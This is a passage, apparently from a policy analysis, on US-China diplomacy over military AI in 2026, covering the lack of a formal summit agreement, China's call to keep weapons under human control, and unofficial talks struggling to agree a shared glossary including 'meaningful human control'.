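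The talks of 2026 have not provided a better test of the three explanations, all of which predict that China would accept the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. In Beijing, such proposals would naturally go to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which formally handles both AI and nuclear weapons. Washington has no single equivalent. In June, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation, but he again called only for weapons to remain under human control.

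Unofficial talks have had trouble even with vocabulary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams saw a need for each side to write its own glossary, so that each could tell exactly what the other meant. By October 2025 they had still not finalised a joint one, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, a term absent from the American side's vocabulary. Jiang has since urged the two countries to agree on a definition, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.
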